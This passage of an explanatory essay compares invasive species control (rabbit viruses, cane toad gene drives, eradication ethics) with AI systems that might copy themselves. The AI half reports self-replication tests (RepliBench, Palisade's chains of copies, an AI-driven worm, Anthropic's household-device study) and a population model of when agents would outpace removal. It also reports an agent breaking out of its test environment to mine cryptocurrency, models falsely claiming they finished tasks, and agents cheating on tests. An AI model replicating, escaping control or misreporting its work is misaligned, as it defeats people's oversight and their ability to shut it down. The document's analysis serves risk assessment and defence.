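| IV | 50–70% | 29–50 days | 0% | 13% | 34% | 28% |
| V | Under 50% | Most recover | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

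Strains of intermediate virulence spread best because mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus on their mouthparts when they bite through swollen, virus-rich skin. A rabbit with a grade I infection has such skin for only a few days before it dies. A rabbit with a grade V infection survives, but its skin contains less virus and heals sooner. Grade III and IV infections leave a rabbit alive and infectious for longer.

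Suppose a rabbit with the deadliest strain is infectious for 5 days and infects one other rabbit a day, while one with an intermediate strain is infectious for 15 days and infects 0.9 a day. A rabbit with the mildest strain is infectious for 10 days and infects 0.2 a day. In a population with no immunity, each case causes 5 new infections with the deadliest strain, 13.5 with the intermediate strain and 2 with the mildest. The intermediate strain can also persist when rabbits are scarcer, including through a winter with few insects.

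Rabbits also became more resistant to the myxoma virus. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after successive epidemics, raised them until they had lost any antibodies from their mothers, and infected them with the same grade III strain. It killed about 90 per cent of rabbits from populations that had never been exposed to the virus, but only about a quarter of the Lake Urana rabbits born after seven epidemics.

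As wild rabbits became resistant to the myxoma virus, a strain had to be more aggressive to produce the same long infection. When Peter Kerr and colleagues tested Australian viruses from the 1990s, some killed non-resistant laboratory rabbits very quickly by overwhelming their immune systems. Myxoma still kills wild rabbits, but it reduces their numbers much less than it did in 1950.

### The caliciviruses

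By the 1980s CSIRO was looking for another virus. It chose a calicivirus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which destroys the liver and usually kills an adult within two or three days. In 1995 researchers began testing it in fenced pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. That October the virus escaped to the mainland, probably on flies. Attempts to contain it failed, and in 1996 the authorities began releasing it across the country.

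Rabbit numbers fell by up to 95 per cent in some dry areas. The virus was less effective in cool, wet districts, partly because many rabbits there carried a harmless related virus that gave them some protection. The escape benefited farmers, and tests on native animals had found no infections. But the trial was meant to inform a decision about release, and the virus spread before anyone had made one.

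Rabbit numbers slowly rose again during the 2000s as rabbits developed resistance. In 2015 a different calicivirus, RHDV2, appeared in Canberra. It had emerged in France in 2010, and nobody knows how it reached Australia. It can infect rabbits that are immune to the earlier strain, and it kills very young ones, which the earlier strain mostly spares. At monitored sites across Australia, rabbit numbers fell by an average of about 60 per cent between 2014 and 2018.

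The planned successor, a Korean strain called K5, had less effect. It was chosen for its performance in the cool, wet districts, and agencies and landholders released it at hundreds of sites in March 2017. Rabbit numbers fell by about a third on average at those sites, but K5 didn't spread widely. RHDV2 was already circulating, and rabbits that had survived it were probably less vulnerable to K5. Since then, landholders have used K5 mostly as a local treatment that they have to repeat.

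### What the viruses saved

Brian Cooke and colleagues estimated in 2013 that controlling rabbits with viruses had been worth A$70 billion to Australian farming over 60 years, or about A$1.2 billion a year. Rabbits still cost farmers about A$200 million a year. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many rabbits there would have been without the viruses, which nobody can observe. But even a quarter of the estimated benefit would far exceed the cost of the research.

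Farm losses also leave out most of the damage to native plants. In dry country, fewer than one rabbit per hectare can stop some native trees and shrubs from regrowing, so a density that farmers tolerate may still be too high for these plants.

These benefits last only as long as researchers keep looking for the next virus. Governments and livestock producers have paid for much of the recent work through fixed-term projects, many run by the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions. CSIRO scientists have learned to grow miniature rabbit livers from cells, which lets them study caliciviruses and select new strains with fewer live animals. They are also examining whether genetic methods could work in rabbits. Neither line of research is a reason to expect rabbit numbers to fall again as they did in 1950.

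Successful pest control makes its funding harder to defend, because people no longer see the damage. *Victoria fruit fly funding renewed as cases rise by 183%*, a FreshPlaza article, describes a Goulburn Murray Valley programme against the Queensland fruit fly, a native Australian pest. Numbers fell by more than 95 per cent in 2017 and by a further 60 per cent in 2018, leaving at most 2 per cent of the original population. They rose after the state cut funding from 2020, and have increased by 183 per cent since 2021. Weather also affects fruit flies, so the cut may not explain the whole increase. The state has since restored some funding, but less than half of what local councils and growers requested.

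### Genetic methods for cane toads

No virus has reduced cane toad numbers the way myxoma reduced rabbit numbers. In the 1990s, CSIRO tested viruses from the toads' native range, but the viruses also killed Australian frogs. Researchers have since turned to methods that affect only toads.

Scientists at Macquarie University in Sydney have edited a gene in cane toads so that the tadpoles never turn into adults. Cane toad tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species, so a tadpole that stays in the pond could keep eating later clutches. These tadpoles can't breed, which makes them safer to release but means people would have to keep adding them to each pond. The method is still experimental, and a release would need approval from Australia's gene technology regulator.

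A gene drive would spread by itself. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose that one toad in 1,000 carries a perfect drive on both chromosomes, that the drive does no harm to carriers and that toads mate at random. After ten generations, about 64 per cent of toads would carry it. An ordinary gene with no advantage would be no more common than at the start. If the drive also made every carrier develop as a male, females would become scarce and the population would shrink.

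Sourbut thinks a gene drive is much less likely to go wrong than a virus, because toads don't interbreed with other species while viruses can move to new hosts. That protects Australian frogs, but if a ship carried a few edited toads to Central or South America, where cane toads are native, the drive could spread through a population that nobody wanted to remove. Some researchers therefore favour drives designed to fade after several generations. No one has shown that any drive works in cane toads, and a drive that lowers breeding success would favour toads with mutations that block it.

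Sourbut also observes that fighting one self-replicating organism with another usually hasn't worked so far, and names the moth that controls prickly pear in Australia as an exception. The cane toads support this, but the rabbit viruses are another large exception, and Australia's biological control of weeds has repaid its cost many times over. Specialised enemies that researchers test in advance have a better record than generalists like the cane toad.

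### The case for acceptance

Some critics think people should stop trying to kill established species. Kopnina and Coghlan (2022), in *Invasion biology and its discontents*, argue that words such as "invasive", "alien", "pest" and "feral" express a belief that human lives matter vastly more than those of other animals. They think these labels make it easier to kill animals without moral consideration, and that biologists should drop them and rename their discipline. They also discuss an argument by the philosophers C.E. Abbate and Bob Fischer that it is wrongful discrimination to treat a cat in Australia, but not a native bilby, as unworthy of existence, because the two animals have equal moral worth.

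Other critics dispute the harm, arguing that introduced species can add to local diversity, that some are threatened in their original homes, and that the mixed communities they form are a new kind of nature. Kopnina and Coghlan take this seriously but don't fully accept it, pointing out that biodiversity may need thousands or millions of years to recover. They also concede that a poor success rate doesn't by itself make an eradication attempt wrong. Their own case therefore rests mainly on the moral standing of each animal.

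Invasion biologists can reply that the labels describe real ecological effects, and that a duty to protect threatened species usually outweighs the duty to spare individuals of a common one. They can also accept the concern for individuals and point out that sparing the mice on Gough Island, for example, lets them go on eating albatross chicks. Compassionate conservationists, who prioritise the welfare of individual animals, follow the principle "First do no harm". That principle favours inaction if killing an animal is worse than letting another die, but it is less persuasive where people brought the predator to the island and so share responsibility for what it does.

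Kopnina and Coghlan also object that farm animals do great ecological damage without attracting the same labels. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but farm animals are easier to control, because a herd of cattle will disappear if the farmer stops breeding it, while a feral herd replaces itself. This difference does not affect the worth of an individual cow or pig.

The ethical case is strongest against methods that cause prolonged suffering. Myxomatosis leaves rabbits swollen, blind and feverish, and the strains of intermediate virulence, which spread best, also keep them ill the longest. The calicivirus kills much faster. Someone who accepts lethal control can still prefer the faster disease, and can count the animals' suffering against a method when comparing a virus with poison, fences or no action.

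Concern for individual animals can also favour eradication over permanent suppression. Crews killed 5,036 pigs on Santa Cruz Island and then stopped. Holding a herd of 1,000 steady at an annual growth multiplier of 1.77 means killing 435 a year, so the total passes 5,036 in the twelfth year and keeps rising. If eradication is impossible, managers have to weigh an endless cull against the harm the animals would do without one. For a species that does little harm, leaving it alone may well be better.

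Agencies already accept many introduced species in practice because they cannot remove them. Acceptance can also grow with time. People brought dingoes to Australia several thousand years ago, and the dingoes may have helped wipe out the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, on the mainland. Some conservationists now value dingoes because they help control foxes and feral cats, though many farmers still kill them to protect livestock.

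## Which AI systems could sustain themselves after release

An AI system can replace its losses, as rabbits and pigs do by breeding, only if something makes new working copies as old ones stop. The core of such a system is a model, a large set of numbers called *weights* that fits in an ordinary computer file. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. A working copy needs the file, a machine with enough memory, and the software to run the model. Copies disappear when someone deletes the file, switches off the machine or stops paying for it.

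Open weights that people keep and run are not self-sustaining, because they depend on people to last. Neither is an agent left running on computing power that someone pays for. An agent that obtains new machines and copies itself could be self-sustaining. Researchers have produced short chains of such copies in tests, but none of the studies and reports described here identifies a self-sustaining population outside tests.

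### Open weights that people keep and run

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file for anyone to copy and run. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in June 2026 with GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivals leading American models as an agent and costs about half as much to run, and users can download it and remove its safety controls.

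Z.ai can't recall those copies. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no company controls where open models run. But the weights don't copy themselves. If people stopped downloading and storing them, disks would fail, owners would delete old files, and nothing would replace the lost copies. The unaided λ of open weights is therefore below 1, like that of the pig herd that a hunting club restocks every year.

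This matters less for weights than for pigs, because a single remaining file can be copied again. Suppose 10,000 people hold a copy of a model, and 30 per cent of the remaining holders delete theirs each year. After 20 years about eight copies are left, and any of their owners could put the file back online. Open weights can therefore last for decades without being self-sustaining.

A stored file does no harm until someone runs it. The harm then depends on what users do, as with other kinds of misuse, since they still control the system even though its developer has lost control of it.

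### An agent on computing power that someone pays for

Suppose a company sets up an agent to answer customers' emails and then forgets about it. The company unintentionally keeps the agent running because its card is still charged for the server. When a payment fails, the hosting firm switches the server off, and no other copy takes the agent's place.

AI agents that earned their own money could form a self-sustaining population. If hosting firms closed each copy's account after six months on average, each copy would have to pay its own rent for that time and also set up and fund one replacement to keep the population steady. Such a population would be self-sustaining even though it bought its computing power, because the hosting firms would be treating it as an ordinary customer and not trying to keep it alive.

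The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of the necessary skills in 2025 with *RepliBench*. Models could use the websites of firms that rent out computing power, choose machines of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. However, they all failed a simple identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated ID. AISI expected better image generators to help models pass the check, so this result is a poor guide to models released since.

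Slight evidence also suggests that agents can try to get resources without being told to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. To sustain itself, an agent would then have to spend such money on machines and copies of itself.

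The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* discusses agents that might copy their personality instead of their weights. Such a copy could be very small because the model could stay on a company's servers, but the company could then cut off every copy that relied on it. The post also describes Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents run and copy themselves on a network with no central control. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

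### The skills an agent needs to copy itself

An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't need to pay for computing power, but it still has to install itself on them and stay there. RepliBench divides replication into four skills: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running beyond human control. AISI tested each skill separately, using 20 families of tasks in a sealed environment.

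The best of seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so even a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would score 52 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The models were weakest at installing copies and keeping access to machines.

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model can't replicate, since a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't complete the whole process. A model that passes them all may still fail to combine them. The scores could also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refused once they noticed the setting was simulated.

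Models have since improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on its self-replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though it found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In a 2025 experiment by other researchers, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. Whether models try to replicate unprompted matters a lot for accidents, but much less if a person can tell an agent to spread.

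### Palisade's chains of copies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the whole sequence by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, the researchers instructed an agent on one machine to take over a second machine and install a working model there. They had made the second machine easy to break into and given it no further defences. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request.

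| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The 6 and 81 per cent rates come from two Claude models, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and February 2026 respectively. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. The 81 per cent rate therefore measures how often the newer Claude model installed Qwen on an easy target. The highest rate for a model copying itself was 33 per cent.

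Air and colleagues treat the results for Claude and GPT as a guide to what open models will be able to do as they catch up. A comparison of two Qwen models supports this view. One with 35 billion parameters never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs.

Whether to count refusals depends on who releases the model. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. Those refusals would help if an unaltered model received such an instruction, but would do little to stop someone who had downloaded the weights and trained the refusals away.

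The copies could also make copies. When the researchers started new runs from machines that an agent had already taken over, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy would have to try about 17 such machines to leave one successor on average before someone removed it, compared with only three at 33 per cent. A population's λ thus depends as much on the number of suitable machines and how long each copy survives as on the success rate.

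In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. With no further human help, it copied itself to the United States, and successive copies went on to Finland and India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. But they had supplied all the machines, each with a powerful data-centre processor, and had made it easy for the agent to get from one to the next. The test shows that an AI can copy itself along a chain of machines, but not how long the chain would last if people were defending those machines.

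### A worm that runs on captured machines

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Most worms follow fixed instructions, so they stop spreading when they run out of machines where those instructions work. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that uses a language model to study each target and work out how to infect it.

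According to the project's page on CleverHans, the model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each captured machine gives the worm either more computing power or access to more of the network. A machine too weak to run a model can still help the worm spread, so suitable hardware is less of a limit than it was in Palisade's tests.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives success rates for what appears to be the same worm. It found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it in about 53 per cent of those cases, and copied itself after 88 per cent of the successful exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for copying itself, so the 88 per cent is weak evidence of whether it could have done that step without them.

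### Anthropic's study of household devices

On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". They investigated whether small models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices, which are often poorly secured and have no single owner who could shut them all down.

The fullest press account is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, successfully set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips.

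The team also split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph would take between five and six minutes.

A separate experiment tested copying on a network of eight simulated devices that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model completed the copying sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Access to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help the small models because, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), they couldn't formulate useful requests to it.

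GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, though. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. The researchers kept that server running, and GLM-5.2 could not have directed any more copying if they had switched it off. The spread therefore depended on human support, as the agent on a rented server did.

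The models that can complete the sequence are currently too big to run on the devices. Anthropic's researchers project that a model of about 30 billion parameters will be capable enough by the end of 2026. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They call it a rough indicator, and a small model that matched GLM-5.2's general score might still fail to complete the sequence.

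One result suggests that small models could improve without new training. When copies of Qwen left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later generations.

### Could the copies outpace their removal?

Anthropic estimates that a population of small replicators would double every few days. The main delay is that models run slowly on cheap hardware. At the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up one new copy, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours.

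Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by agents, even at 28 hours each. That total is correct, but the copies would share the work. If their number doubled every 28 hours, one copy would become about two million after 21 doublings, which takes less than four weeks. The four-week figure assumes that every attempt succeeds and nobody removes a copy, so it is a lower limit on the time needed.

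Whether the population is self-sustaining also depends on how quickly people remove copies. The best comparison is Mirai, a worm without AI that infects household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notification.

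The table applies those removal rates to 1,000 copies of a hypothetical replicator. It shows how many would exist after 14 days if the rates stayed constant and applied equally to new and old copies.

| Doubling time without removal | No removal | 74% removed in 14 days | 92% removed in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 25,400 | 6,600 | 2,000 |
| 5 days | 7,000 | 1,800 | 560 |
| 7 days | 4,000 | 1,040 | 320 |

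Under quarantine, such a population would have to double in less than about 3.8 days to grow, so a doubling time of "every few days" is too vague to show whether it would grow or die out.

The removal rate for an AI replicator could also be quite different from Mirai's. Mirai runs in memory and disappears when the device restarts, whereas a replicator saved to storage might survive. But a model that occupies several gigabytes and slows down someone's television would be easier to notice than Mirai. In the replication tests, researchers have measured how well agents make copies but have not measured how long those copies would last once people tried to remove them.

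### The sceptics' technical case

Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, as saying that Anthropic's copying test was "engineered to succeed". He objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. Palisade also used easy targets, but its agents had to find a way in.

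Anthropic's researchers accept part of Kurtzer's objection and call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. However, easy ways to break in are more realistic for household devices than for servers. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, grew to more than two million, most of them Android TV boxes, without needing AI to spread. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of the headline than as evidence that such devices are safe.

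Another objection is that replication would be easy to notice. Sceptics told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good argument against the spread of large models. It is weaker for a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and home networks are usually unmonitored. But a model split across many devices has to keep sending data between them, and the 15 TV boxes benefited from sharing a local network. Few homes have 15 of them, and a group spread across the internet would run more slowly.

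Instead of sending weights from its own machine, an agent could have the new machine download them from a public site. Some of Palisade's agents did this without being told to. A download from a public site is a less unusual transfer, but the site's owners could slow the spread by removing the file.

Suitable hardware is also scarce. Palisade's Qwen models needed one or two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the people who pay for such machines have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Cheaper devices are plentiful but can run only weak models. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, in which a model with 1 billion parameters obeyed Saxton's rules but then switched on a garage light that didn't exist. That model was far smaller than any in Anthropic's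 study, so the test illustrates the problem but doesn't show where the limit lies.

Even a huge population of small models would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined output of about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. This would limit how much reasoning the copies could do, but would not by itself stop them from persisting. Hijacked devices can also cause damage that requires little reasoning, such as flooding a website with traffic.

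Tom's Hardware suggests that a hybrid would be more practical, with ordinary code doing the routine work and a model helping only when something unexpected happens. Most infected devices would then never have to run a model. Ordinary code can spread very quickly, so days of setup time on each device would no longer slow the population's growth. In the near term, a hybrid looks more likely to produce a self-sustaining population than a model that copies its full weights onto every television.

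Some of the scepticism concerns Anthropic's motives. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Infobae adds that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people see open weights as dangerous, though this doesn't make the experiment false. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the projected date more than the measurements, because the projection relied more on judgement.

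### Has it happened outside tests?

Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing in October that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the experiments did not demonstrate autonomous spread across real household devices. Agents acted outside their limits in several incidents in 2026, but an agent that escapes once without copying itself, like a pig that breaks through a fence and never breeds, does not start a self-sustaining population.

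The lack of a known case is good evidence against a large, fast-growing population, which would produce a lot of traffic and many infected machines for researchers to examine. It is weaker evidence against a few hundred slow copies on neglected devices. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is, saying "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

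## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-sustaining population of AI agents. The record of invasive species suggests an argument about how that would go, with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI system that people release, or that escapes, could replace its own losses.
2. Removing the copies early would be far cheaper than removing them late.
3. People would tend to notice the population late.
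4. To eliminate it, people would have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, everywhere the system runs.
5. Someone could release it again afterwards.
6. Containment must therefore rest mainly on prevention and a fast response.

If no AI system could replace the copies it lost, defenders could wait for the remaining copies to disappear. If a population of copies were still easy to remove late, or if people reliably noticed one within hours, defenders could let some systems escape and remove them afterwards.

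### Why would an AI system keep copying itself?

AI agents have copied themselves in tests, but onto machines that researchers had made easy to enter, so nobody knows how well they would do against real defences. Some critics have a more basic doubt about whether AI would have any motive to spread. Pigs breed because natural selection gave them the drive to do so. *Instrumental succession* argues that much speculation about AI wrongly treats it like an organism, whose ultimate goal is to reproduce. The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model has no stake in its own future and will do nothing if nobody asks it anything.

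A population doesn't need a motive to persist, though. Boudry himself notes that a virus can do great damage without wanting anything. A person could tell an agent to copy itself and pass the instruction on, or an agent might take extra computing power to finish some other task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents routinely cheated on the hardest tasks. The piece attributes the cheating to companies training models to solve problems by whatever means they can find.

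This reply works well for deliberate release but less well for accidents, because an agent that took over a second machine to finish a task would have no obvious reason to keep copying itself once the task was done.

### A growth equation for agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a population of agents would grow. They count *units*, active AI systems that can help add more units. A stored file is not a unit, and a controller with several subagents counts as one unit if they act together. A group can add a unit by copying itself, by installing an open model on stolen computing power, or by recruiting an agent that is already running.

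Their equation for units that work together is:

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

- N is the number of units, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ (tau) is the average time that an attempt to add units takes.
- p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds for each existing unit.
- μ (mu) is the share of units lost during one attempt.

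The population holds steady when the bracket is zero, which happens when p = μ/κ. It grows above that success rate and shrinks below it.

Suppose that μ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, so the break-even success rate is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. If there are 1,000 units and each attempt takes a week, the group loses 200 units a week and a success adds 500. At a success rate of 40 per cent, the expected gain is 200 units, which covers the losses. In the first week, the population shrinks by an average of 50 units at a success rate of 30 per cent and grows by an average of 50 at 50 per cent. If κ were no larger than μ, the population could not grow even if every attempt succeeded.

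The equation gives the average population size, which can mislead when the whole group depends on one attempt at a time. In this example, each success multiplies the population by 1.3 and each failure multiplies it by 0.8. At a 40 per cent success rate, a typical run of five weeks has two successes and three failures, which reduces 1,000 units to about 865. The average stays at 1,000 only because a few lucky populations grow a lot. For a typical population to hold steady, about 46 per cent of attempts would have to succeed.

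### How collaboration creates a critical size

If units work alone, each has its own chance of success, q, which doesn't depend on how many others there are. The break-even rate is still μ/κ, but a population of ten grows or shrinks by the same proportion as one of ten thousand. In Palisade's tests, each success added one copy, so κ is 1 and the break-even rate is μ. The best self-copying rate, 33 per cent, would sustain a population that lost less than a third of its copies in the time one attempt takes, provided that targets stayed as easy.

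Collaboration changes this because a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which agents divide up the branches and share what they find. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work but rescues only a fixed share of the attempts that would otherwise fail. From this they derive

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

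Here p_ref is the success rate of a group that someone has tested, N_ref is the size of that group, and β (beta) measures how much extra agents help. If β is 0.035, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A group smaller than the critical population shrinks and a larger one grows, even though the individual agents are the same. This is a strong Allee effect, which can also cause a small release of animals to die out. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and β is 0.035, which makes the critical population about 463.

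The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table uses the 40 per cent break-even rate from above and a more capable group, then changes one number at a time.

| Example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 16 agents succeed 30% of the time, β = 0.035, μ = 0.2, κ = 0.5 | 1,300 |
| Same, but 16 agents succeed 35% of the time | 160 |
| Same, but β = 0.069 | 150 |
| Same, but β = 0.025 | 7,600 |
| Same, but μ = 0.3 | 140 million |

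The two alternative values of β are the highest and lowest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to OpenAI's results on a test in which agents wrote working exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI tested groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, so each fit uses three data points. The difference between the two values of β alone changes the critical population about fifty-fold.

The last row is encouraging for defenders, since raising the share of agents they remove from 20 to 30 per cent makes growth almost impossible. But if better models raised the success rate of 16 agents to 60 per cent, those 16 would be enough to break even.

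A company that tests 16 agents and finds they couldn't sustain themselves has not shown that 10,000 couldn't. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend enlarging groups gradually under controlled conditions and estimating the threshold again for each new model.

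### What the toy model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their main assumptions are:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- κ stays constant, so the agents never run short of computing power, stolen credentials or other agents to recruit.
- μ stays constant, so a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.
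- Each small increase in search depth resolves the same share of the remaining failures, and the cost of searching rises exponentially with depth.
- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents.

They test alternatives to the last assumption, using the example with a threshold of 463. If work rises more slowly than the number of agents, as N^0.72, the threshold becomes 1,714. If a shared bottleneck makes useful work level off at a scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, and no population of any size can grow if β is below about 0.026. If crowding reduces useful work, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

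The constant loss rate is the assumption I would expect to fail first in practice,

 because a larger population produces more traffic and more complaints. If defenders removed a growing share of the agents as their number rose, growth would stop at some higher level and the population would settle there. Such a population would still be self-sustaining, much like an invasive species that has filled its habitat.

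### Is early removal cheaper, and does detection come late?

If groups of agents had a critical size below which they dwindled, defenders who acted early would have an advantage that pig hunters don't have. They could reduce a group below that size without having to find every agent. This works only if the agents depend on each other, because a single surviving agent that can replace itself fast enough alone can rebuild the group.

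The cost of delay is harder to compare. An invasion of weeds gets more expensive because crews have more ground to search, whereas one software fix can reach a million machines for little more than it costs to reach a thousand. Suppose that analysing the agents and writing a fix costs $5 million:

| Machines infected | Remote fix at $1 a machine | Visit or replacement at $200 a machine |
|---|---|---|
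| 1,000 | $5.0 million | $5.2 million |
| 2 million | $7 million | $405 million |

Early removal is far cheaper than late removal only in the right-hand column, which is realistic for cheap household devices that nobody updates. On well-managed machines, the main harm from waiting would be the damage done in the meantime.

Late detection is also less certain for AI than for weeds. Readers commenting on one of Boudry's essays argue that an AI system with large computing needs could not hide them. But a new population is small, and the important measure of delay is how many times it doubles before anyone responds. If agents double every three days, they multiply about 25-fold in two weeks. An animal population that doubles every year takes about four years and eight months to grow as much. A two-week response would be very fast for pest control but could still be too slow for AI. Late detection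 of AI populations remains a guess, since nobody has a record of how long they go unnoticed.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the agents stay much the same as their number grows. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels considered what would happen if AI systems evolved.

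AI could evolve in a *breeder* scenario, where people decide which systems to copy and control the copying, or in an *ecosystem* scenario, where nobody decides and the systems that persist and spread best become more common. Human Progress similarly distinguishes domestic from feral animals by whether people control their reproduction.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two examples from Müller and colleagues. The first, Tierra, is a sealed computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites and deception that nobody designed. In the second, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, and scores on programming tests largely determine which agents produce further versions. Müller and colleagues think such work is edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies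 that it is still breeding, because people set the tests.

Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that companies select AI systems for obedience, as breeders selected dogs, and that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. But they accept that AI could be gravely dangerous if it reproduced without supervision.

Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which don't help a cow escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but a chess program has no tools to escape with. An agent that can run commands is more like the systems in dispute.

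Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk but points out that dog breeders also selected by behaviour for thousands of years. But AI operates on a different scale from dog breeding. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. A company that uses the model for a million tasks a day should expect ten such failures each day.

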